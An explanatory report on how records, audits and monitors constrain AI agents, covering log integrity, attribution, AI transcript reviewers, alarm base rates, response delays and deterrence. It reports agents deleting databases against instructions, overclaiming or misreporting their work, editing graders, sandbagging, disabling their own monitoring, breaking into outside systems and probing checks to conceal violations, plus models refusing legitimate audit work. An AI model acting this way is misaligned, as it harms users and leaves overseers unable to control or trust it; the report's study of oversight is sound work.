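A hash chain preserves an entry whether or not it is true. If a fault in the retailer's program had logged Anna's address when the email went to Arno, the chain would have preserved the wrong address. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes publishing hashes of agents' records on a blockchain, warns that doing so doesn't automatically prove authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness.

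A chain also does not reveal an entry that the system never wrote. Zhao and colleagues describe the same limit: "No field reveals an event that was never written." If the recording program had missed the email, the chain would have ended at entry 2, and the auditor's copy of the latest hash would have matched it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves the system nothing to protect.

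Finding such omissions requires a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. The retailer could compare the agent's log with its mail server's list of deliveries, checking in both directions. A delivery missing from the agent's log points to an omission, while a log entry with no matching delivery points to a false entry or a message that failed to go out. The comparison would miss a message that the agent sent through some other service, because it would appear in neither record.

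### Accurate records that don't connect

A dispute can remain unsettled even when every record is accurate. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, published by Fortune in August, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The shop shows that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service shows the charge. Nothing in the three records links the charge to the task the user set.

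The order could go through because the user had given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier. The agent's software held an access token, a piece of data showing that it may use the account, and this token permitted purchases. The instruction not to buy stayed with the agent's provider, so the shop could not check the order against it.

An investigator who obtained all three records might make a good guess by matching their times and amounts. But suppose the user had given the agent two tasks that afternoon, one to find a shirt without buying it and another to buy a shirt as a present. The charge would fit either task, but the agent would have exceeded its authority only if it had bought the shirt while doing the first.

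Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that would accompany every request and appear in every company's records. The agent's provider would also sign a record linking that number to the user's account, the agent and the limits the user approved. These additions would establish which task the charge belonged to. Luitel also wants the shop to check the signed limits before completing an order, which would have stopped the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records that can show a user's approved limits, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long each company must keep the evidence.

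### Attribution when agents share credentials

The same difficulty arises within one company. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A valid credential shows that somebody has given the sender access, but not whose authority the agent used or for which task.

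Suppose the retailer's billing, returns and marketing agents all send email through one account, and 300 customers receive a discount code that the retailer never meant to offer. The mail server's log shows the same sender for every message, so the retailer can't use it to work out which agent to switch off. The agents' own logs may show which one sent the codes, but then the retailer depends on all three logs being complete. If each agent had its own credentials, as PCI SSC recommends, the mail server would record which agent sent each message.

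Separate credentials identify the agent that acted, but not always the one that started the work. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log shows the call and the agent that made it, but not the agent that handed over the task or how the add-on came into use. Bindschaedler and colleagues record such handovers by storing, in the second agent's log entry, the hash of the entry in which the first agent requested the work. In a simulated incident, following this link led directly to the relevant handover, while a keyword search of an ordinary log returned 13 handovers, only one of them relevant.

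Reconstructing responsibility afterwards works poorly without such links. Nian and colleagues report on a method that embeds a statistical signal in each agent's wording so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments correctly. In a harder test, with every agent's identifier removed, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on attribution to agents, although the alternatives scored 4.2% at most.

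### The agent's own account

Agents also describe their work in final reports and answers to questions. These descriptions can look like evidence, but the model generates them the same way as any other text, and they may not match what the surrounding system recorded.

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr says it had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then admitted running unauthorised commands and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

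The agent's account of the damage was wrong. It told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

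SaaStr described the agent as lying, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. It may simply have produced a plausible answer to a question it had no means of answering. Either way, the evidence an auditor would need about what remained of the database was in Replit's backups, and the agent's statement nearly led SaaStr to give up on them. The agent's confession deserves the same caution, because its explanation that it had "panicked" is also text the model generated after the event.

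Misreporting of this kind is also common in tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with transcripts of their tool calls. Seeing a single line unique to a file counted as looking at it, yet the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, either because it claimed a complete review (52.8% of incomplete runs) or because it did not mention the gap.

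Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. A language model classified the reports, so some labels may be wrong, but the researchers used the transcripts to measure directly which files the agents had read. The tasks were feasible, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything.

A true entry in the system's log can also support a false conclusion in the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent said a program would start without hanging, although its test hadn't used the program's actual services. An auditor who sees "test passed" in the log needs to find out what the test covered.

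Records from the surrounding system are better evidence than the agent's own words, but only for what that system observes. The retailer's program can record the exact recipient of an email because it passes the address to the mail server. If the log also has a "reason" field that the agent fills in, that field is evidence only that the agent wrote those words. The system's records also lose much of their advantage if the agent can access them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened monitoring meant to cover them, and that one then denied it. The retailer should therefore keep the log, and the program that writes it, on a system the agent has no credentials for.

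## Whether anyone reads the record and acts in time

Even a complete and accurate log limits harm only if someone reads it, recognises what went wrong and responds before the harm is complete. If the furniture retailer's agent sends 200 emails a day, an employee who spends 20 seconds on each entry can check them all in a little over an hour. At 20,000 emails a day, the retailer would need about 14 people checking entries full time.

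### How much there is to read

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another.

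Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. The news site Semafor compared the transcripts' combined length to 10,000 typical novels. At eight hours a novel, one person reading full time would need about 40 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. They estimate they used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although part of the total went on the messages and experiments. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The furniture retailer could hardly afford a review like this after a serious incident, and certainly not every week.

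The AI reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly. One reviewer missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, a reviewer didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious, and a second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

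METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also calls a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time available, so the practical alternative to an unreliable reading of records this large was almost no reading at all.

### How well AI models recognise misconduct

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often such readings are right. They used transcripts of AI agents working on METR's test tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled a subset of these transcripts for misconduct, and Hall and Thompson asked several models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the same cases. A second set of transcripts covered risky actions agents had taken for real users.

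Two kinds of misconduct mattered most in the METR transcripts. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a skill that developers might consider dangerous.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that the reviewer flags, because a reviewer that flags every transcript will catch all misconduct. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

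Some of the cheating was easy to recognise. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It changed the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and it described the effect in its written reasoning. Every model that reviewed the transcript agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking. Hall and Thompson also found trickier cases that the models missed.

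The sandbagging result is harder to apply to agents at work. Researchers typically produced the transcripts by telling models to sabotage a task, then editing the instruction out of the models' reasoning. A model that underperforms for other reasons might leave different signs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team could study the models' answers, examine their internal workings and retrain them, but it couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

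People can make up for some of what an automated reviewer misses. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three saboteur models, and its automated auditing agent identified one. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest automated scores for concerning behaviour, so the scores were useful even where the agent's verdict was wrong.

An AI reviewer can also refuse to review the record. Hall and Thompson tried to include Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both declined to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. After the July attack, Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the team tried to use leading AI models, but the models'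 safety filters blocked the attempt. METR's investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without them. An organisation that relies on a model to read its logs should therefore test it beforehand on the log of an attack, because a model that reads ordinary entries may still refuse to read those.

### Why most alarms are false when misconduct is rare

Even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms if misconduct is rare enough. Suppose an organisation reviews 1,000,000 agent runs, of which 1,000 involve misconduct. Its reviewer catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 980 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real.

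In general, let *p* be the share of runs that are bad, *s* the share of bad runs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the same reviewer, the result changes a great deal with *p*:

| Bad runs | True alarms per million runs | False alarms per million runs | Alarms that are real |
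|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

A vendor who tests a reviewer on a collection in which a tenth of the runs are bad can truthfully report that 92% of its alarms are correct. If a customer then uses the same reviewer on agents that misbehave once in a thousand runs, nine in ten of its alarms will be false, even though it is just as good at telling bad runs from good ones.

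When bad runs are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the reviewer in the example caught all 1,000 bad runs instead of 980, that share would still be about 9%. Halving the reviewer's false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise the share to 16%.

The rates that Hall and Thompson measured for sandbagging, 80% detection with 5% false positives, would give a much worse result. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 runs were bad, there would be 800 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about one alarm in 63 would be real. The 0.1% rate of bad runs is invented, and some faults are far more common. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, for instance, most agents that left files unread gave misleading reports. A reviewer looking for faults that common would be right most of the time.

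A second check can remove many false alarms. If the organisation passes all 10,970 alarms in the first example to another reviewer with the same error rates, about 960 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two language models may well misread the same transcripts, particularly if both tend to accept the account of the agent they are reviewing.

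Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't good enough where an organisation must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The reason is that an estimate can correct for errors without anyone working out which alarms were real. If the reviewer flags a share *a* of all runs, then

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the first example, the reviewer flags 1.097% of the runs, so the estimated rate of misconduct is (1.097 − 1) / (98 − 1) = 0.1%, which is correct. But when misconduct is rare, the estimate is accurate only if the organisation knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the reviewer flags 1.1% of harmless runs and the organisation believes it flags 1%, the estimate is about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

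### When alarms exceed what people can review

Staff would need about 1,830 hours, roughly one person's working year, to investigate 10,970 alarms at ten minutes each. If the organisation doesn't have that much time, making the reviewer more sensitive can reduce the number of bad runs that people find.

Suppose employees can investigate 2,800 alarms a year. At a stricter setting, the reviewer catches only 80% of bad runs but wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless ones. It raises 800 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so the employees can investigate them all and find 800 bad runs. If the organisation then switches to the setting that catches 98%, the employees face 10,970 alarms, investigate about a quarter of them, and find about 250 bad runs.

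This loss occurs if they check the alarms in no particular order. If the reviewer scores each run, they can start with the highest scores, as Anthropic's auditor did, and should find about as many bad runs as before. They can't do this if the reviewer only labels runs "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

The example also assumes that the number of bad runs stays the same. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) analyse what happens when those under review adapt, in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. Their model is a game between a regulator, which chooses how much to invest in detection, and a firm, which chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and penalises the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again.

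When penalties are capped, the game has three equilibria, situations in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. The firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning indefinitely. More AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping once the regulator recognises the harm, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may detect more violations and do more work without reducing total harm, which Jin and colleagues call "congestion rather than deterrence".

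The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. The congestion is worse when people must review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. In that case, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

The model is theoretical and concerns firms that deliberately evade regulators, but a similar pattern could arise at the furniture retailer without any evasion. If employees apologise for each misdirected invoice but never fix the customer search that causes the mistakes, the agent will make new ones every week. A better detector would then lead employees to write more apologies without making customers any safer.

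### How fast harm happens and how fast people respond

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a US company that makes rental management software. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, as reported in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Nobody could have read a log entry, understood it and stopped the agent in that time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

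Stopping an agent can take hours, even at a company that builds them. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment meant to contain it. In 2.5 hours, an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS could repeat that agent's deletion a thousand times.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down the next day. OpenAI did not connect their activity to the break-in until 20 July. It then informed Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, according to its technical report. OpenAI says agents' activity had already caused an outage in its internal systems by 4 July, and that it opened a security incident the following day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to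 act on them.

The delays were even longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
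|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs. It then took about four weeks to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an address where the public can report security problems. Staff check that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before they saw the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

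Services Australia confirmed the weakness 88 days after the breach. OpenAI had not emailed the agency until 83 of those days had passed, and checking the inbox every hour would have saved little more than a day. If someone had read the agent's log on the day of the breach and reported what it contained, the agency could have confirmed the weakness nearly three months earlier.

Slow reporting is also common without AI. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the same agency reported to Australia's privacy regulator over seven financial years. In 71% of cases, the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it, though it may have repaired the problems sooner.

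Besides the Medicare breach, OpenAI was late to discover other incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In September, OpenAI adopted disclosure deadlines. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company will publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties, like the Medicare breach, will generally take longer. The deadlines also can't shorten the time before an employee notices an incident, which may have been as long as 54 days in the Medicare case.

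### Automatic responses

A program can respond faster than a person but may still respond too late. OpenAI offers customers a service that reviews their agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the service works asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result of the review. The service can stop a conversation, but the agent may have completed an action before the service flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo that action.

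When OpenAI's monitoring service raises a flag, its response depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. For some types of request, the service can recognise later steps of the same conversation and block them. For others, it can only alert the customer, and it doesn't cover requests made through one older interface. Two customers could therefore both truthfully say that OpenAI monitors their agents, even though the service can halt only one customer's agents.

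When the service blocks a request, customers must also make sure their software stops sending further actions and doesn't automatically retry the blocked task. An alert may show that the service has registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. It advises customers to check their own records and to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

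An alert can also fail to reach anybody. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor kept recording findings that nobody received.

### When a log and a response together are a constraint

Reviewing a record after the event limits damage when the harm builds up slowly. Suppose a fault makes the retailer's agent send five invoices a day to the wrong customers, and customers would normally take 60 days to complain. By then, the agent would have sent 300 invoices to the wrong customers. An employee who reads the log every week and recognises the fault would stop it after at most 35.

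If harm accumulates at a steady rate, one can write *D* for the time the fault would otherwise last and *T* for the time from the first wrong act until somebody stops it. The share of the harm that the review prevents is

(*D* − *T*) / *D*,

or nothing if *T* is as long as *D* or longer. In the invoice example, *D* is 60 days and *T* is at most seven, so the review prevents at least 88% of the harm. At PocketOS, *D* was nine seconds. A company that cut its response time from a week to an hour would have gained nothing there, while the same improvement would spare the retailer's customers most of the remaining 35 misdirected invoices.

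Late review also helps when people can undo the harm, as SaaStr's founder did with Replit's rollback function. PocketOS lost its backups together with its database, so it couldn't recover as easily. A company that relies on repairing damage afterwards has to keep its backups and other recovery tools where the agent can't reach them. Some harms can't be fully repaired even then. Arno Keller may still remember Anna's address after the retailer asks him to delete her invoices.

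The review of the Medicare breach came too late to keep the agent out, but it showed Services Australia a weakness in its portal, which the agency began to repair. The repair should make it harder for another intruder, human or AI, to get in the same way.

A log and a response to it constrain only what the agent would have done afterwards. The people or programs that read the log must recognise problems often enough to matter and be able to stop the agent, take away its access or change its rules. An employee who can only send a report to a manager is part of a constraint if the manager acts on it.

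The retailer's weekly review limits how many invoices go to the wrong people over a year, but it can't stop the agent from deleting the customer database between reviews. For fast and irreversible acts, the retailer needs a check that runs beforehand, such as an approval or a limit on what the agent's credentials allow.

The retailer can measure its response time with a drill. It could create two fictitious customers, have the agent send one customer's invoices to the other, and time how long somebody takes to notice and switch the agent off. If that takes three days, a real fault of the same kind would probably last about as long. If nobody has noticed after a month, the retailer is logging its agent's mistakes but not constraining them.

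## Whether being recorded changes behaviour

A record can also affect behaviour before anyone reads it. A shop assistant who knows the till logs every refund may decide not to pocket money because she expects somebody to check. This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on a fast response.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. Someone tempted to break a rule compares the gain with the sanction, discounted by the chance of getting caught. Write *g* for the gain, *p* for the chance that somebody audits the act, and *s* for the sanction. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

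*p* × *s* > *g*.

A larger sanction can therefore make up for fewer audits. But an audit also needs something to find. If *q* is the chance that evidence of the act survives until the audit, the condition becomes

*p* × *q* × *s* > *g*.

Suppose the assistant could gain €10 from a false refund and would lose €100 if an auditor proved it.

| Chance that the evidence survives (*q*) | Audits needed to deter her |
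|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10% of refunds |
| 0.2 | More than 50% of refunds |
| 0.05 | Auditing every refund isn't enough unless the sanction exceeds €200 |
| 0 | No audit rate or sanction is enough |

Hash chains help keep *q* high, but only for entries the system actually wrote. Deterrence depends on the values the assistant believes. For example, a shop that secretly audits half its refunds deters nobody until people learn about the audits.

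People who expect audits may also put more effort into hiding what they do, which lowers *q*. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that stronger auditing can stop some violations while making the remaining ones harder to catch. Suppose one dishonest employee would gain €6 from an offence and another would gain €30, and the sanction is €100 for both. Hiding an offence takes effort worth €5 and cuts the chance that evidence survives from 1 to 0.2.

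- If the company audits 4% of transactions, an open offence costs €4 in expected sanctions, while a hidden one costs €5.80 including the effort. Both employees offend openly, and the company catches 4% of offences.
- If it audits 15%, an open offence costs €15 and a hidden one €8. The first employee stops, since €8 is more than the gain. The second carries on in secret, and the company catches only 3% of the offences that remain.

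The extra audits halved the number of offenders, but the company now catches a smaller share of offences. It couldn't tell from the number of catches alone how much of the drop in that number came from better conduct and how much from offenders hiding their offences better.

### Recording with and without a response

Police departments across the United States bought body cameras partly because they hoped officers would behave better when recorded. In Washington, DC, researchers working with the police randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, tracked uses of force, civilian complaints, arrests and court outcomes for at least seven months and found no statistically significant effect on any of them.

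The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 97 fewer uses to 245 more. The estimate for complaints was 57 more per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41.

This surprised many people because the most commonly cited earlier trial, in Rialto, California, in 2012, had suggested that cameras had a calming effect, as Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* reported. The Rialto researchers assigned cameras to shifts, so the same officer wore one on some shifts and not on others. Yokum and colleagues warn that habits from one kind of shift can carry over to the other. That would usually hide an effect rather than create one, so it doesn't explain the Rialto result. The Washington trial is still the better guide, because it compared different officers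 and was the largest of its kind at the time. In trials elsewhere, force rose at some sites and fell at others.

Yokum and colleagues considered whether something had masked a real effect of the cameras in Washington. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras might have influenced both groups, but neither group's recorded use of force or complaints changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders filming on their phones might already have had any effect that the cameras could have, but the cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer bystanders are filming. The simplest remaining explanation is that the cameras don't change behaviour, perhaps because officers stop noticing them.

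The amount of footage may also have mattered. Officers assigned cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, with an average length of more than 11 minutes. For 1,189 officers, that is about 145,000 hours a year, which would take 80 people working full-time all year to watch. An officer could reasonably expect that nobody would view most of it unless someone complained. The trial measured the effect of being assigned a camera, so it can't show how officers would have behaved if they had known that a supervisor would watch a particular recording.

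*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a 2018 trial at a large academic medical centre that separated recording from the response to it more directly. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. That night, 219 of them received an email and the other 225 did not. The email said that the centre had identified the access, knew of no work-related reason for it, and regarded unauthorised access as a privacy violation.

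| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The system logged and flagged both groups in the same way. Of the employees who were recorded but not warned, 40% repeated the offence, mostly by going back to the same patient's record. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the warned employees were responding to the message and whatever they thought might follow it.

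The trial has some weaknesses. Its title calls it nonrandomised, but according to the text, the centre chose the recipients at random. One author worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals. The methods section describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another article. These weaknesses don't make chance a likely explanation for a gap between 2% and 40%, but the effect may be larger or smaller at other hospitals. The email may also have worked partly by telling employees they were breaking a rule, rather than by making them expect punishment.

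US truck drivers also changed their behaviour when a record came with enforcement. When the Congressional Research Service published *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), federal law allowed them to work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of those. Drivers used to keep paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all semi-trucks have had to carry electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate.

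In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the effects of federally mandated monitoring devices in trucks, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on drivers' hours, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

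For the first few months, officials mainly educated drivers rather than penalising them. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), the researchers' own article in EHS Today, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% shortly after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. Some of the further drop may have come from carriers that installed the devices late, but it is what one would expect if penalties matter as well as records.

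In the two cases where behaviour improved, people had good reason to expect someone to notice a particular act. An inspector could stop a truck and check its log, and the hospital employee had just received an email about what she did that evening. The rules were also easy to check. Software can tell whether a driver exceeded 11 hours or an employee belonged to a patient's care team, but judging whether an officer needed to use force takes a person who understands the situation. These settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The hospital trial is stronger evidence because everything except the email was the same for both groups.

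### Behaviour that the record doesn't cover

The truck drivers improved only on the rule that the devices monitored. At single-truck carriers, violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement". Drivers who can no longer work extra hours can still cover more miles, and earn more, by driving faster.

The mandate was supposed to reduce crashes caused by tired drivers. In 2015, the Department of Transportation estimated that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. But Scott and colleagues found that crashes among small carriers didn't fall and may have risen.

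Simple before-and-after figures are less informative. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* gives an average of 1,717 truck accidents a week before the mandate and 1,912 during the lenient period, but the lenient period fell mostly in winter, when roads are worse. The comparison between small and large carriers accounts for the weather, since both drove through the same winter, although they may have differed in other ways.

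In terms of the deterrence condition, the devices raised *p* and *q* for only one offence. A similar shift could happen among people who run AI agents. If the furniture retailer disciplines its staff for every misdirected invoice but never checks for unanswered requests, the staff have a reason to set the agent to ignore any request that looks doubtful. The log would then contain fewer errors, but more customers would not receive the invoices they asked for.

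### Whether the condition carries over to AI agents

An AI agent has no wages or career to lose. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that developers set during training, and these usually stay the same while a customer uses it. The retailer can switch its agent off after the Keller email, but that doesn't change the weights. If the retailer switches it on again the next day with the same instructions and tools, it is just as likely to confuse two customers called Keller.

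Deterrence is also poorly suited to preventing that confusion. The agent had nothing to gain by sending Anna's invoices to Arno. A sanction can discourage deliberate misconduct and perhaps make people more careful, but it can't make anyone avoid an error they don't recognise.

Gans and Holden argue that, for deliberate misconduct, developers have an advantage over employers. Employers can't fine people more than they own, and people turn down jobs that carry ruinous penalties. With an AI agent, the developer writes the training objective, the score that training pushes the model to increase, and can subtract as many points as it likes for a violation. In their theoretical model, rare random audits are enough to deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

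- Evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether an audit will follow.
- The developer can make the sanction as large as necessary, rather than only withholding the reward for the task.

If all three conditions hold, auditing one run in a thousand can deter a violation worth 10 points if the sanction exceeds 10,000 points. Removing any of the conditions changes this result.

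If an agent can erase the evidence by giving up less than it gains from a violation, no sanction or audit rate will deter every type of agent. The agent may give up very little, since it can use the developer's computing resources to hide the evidence. The developer then has to protect the evidence better, make the agent give up more to hide it, or reduce what the agent gains from a violation.

The second condition matters most when audits are rare. Suppose an agent can spend 2 points' worth of effort to find out whether an audit will follow, and then commits a violation that gains it 10 points only when none will. If the developer audits a fraction *p* of runs, the agent gains (1 − *p*) × 10 − 2 points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 80%. Increasing the sanction wouldn't change this result, because the agent never incurs it.

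Language models respond to foreseeable audits in simpler settings too. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes games in which models reported the factors behind a decision and then received feedback on their scores over several rounds. The models left out more of the factors that had mattered when the chance of an audit depended on their own reports. The paper treats these results as evidence of the direction of the effect, not of a stable pattern of behaviour.

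The third condition fails when an agent can't solve a task honestly and getting caught cheating only forfeits the reward. Suppose a task is worth 10 points and stopping earns nothing. Even if the developer catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns 1 point on average, which is more than stopping earns. Giving the agent 2 points for stopping would make stopping the better choice.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which could deprive them of no more than the credit for the task. They also expected a check on how they had found their answers, and they attacked other systems to learn about this check and get round it. OpenAI's grader didn't perform that check. The prospect of oversight changed these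 agents' behaviour, but largely by making them try to hide what they did.

Gans and Holden say that evidence of the main violation survived. They conclude that the other two conditions failed because the sanction was too small and OpenAI had set the grader in advance, which made the grader worth studying.

Gans and Holden's analysis is theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that it doesn't measure how often real agents break rules. Gans and Holden also note that a sanction written into an objective need not change how an agent ranks its options. A developer can subtract 10,000 points as a sanction in training and still get a model that behaves differently in situations the training didn't cover.

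### Telling an agent that it is recorded

A developer or customer can also tell an agent about the record. Ghosh (2026) tried this in *Truthgate* with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to write short programs, but on 60 tasks one of the tests required a wrong answer, so a program could pass only by cheating. The model cheated by what Ghosh calls special-casing, which means writing code to fit the faulty test, for instance by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer it required.

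Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's instructions and ran the same tasks again.

| Sentence added | Tasks on which the model cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

None of the sentences mentioned a penalty. The model still passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks in each condition, so the notices did little or no harm to its honest work.

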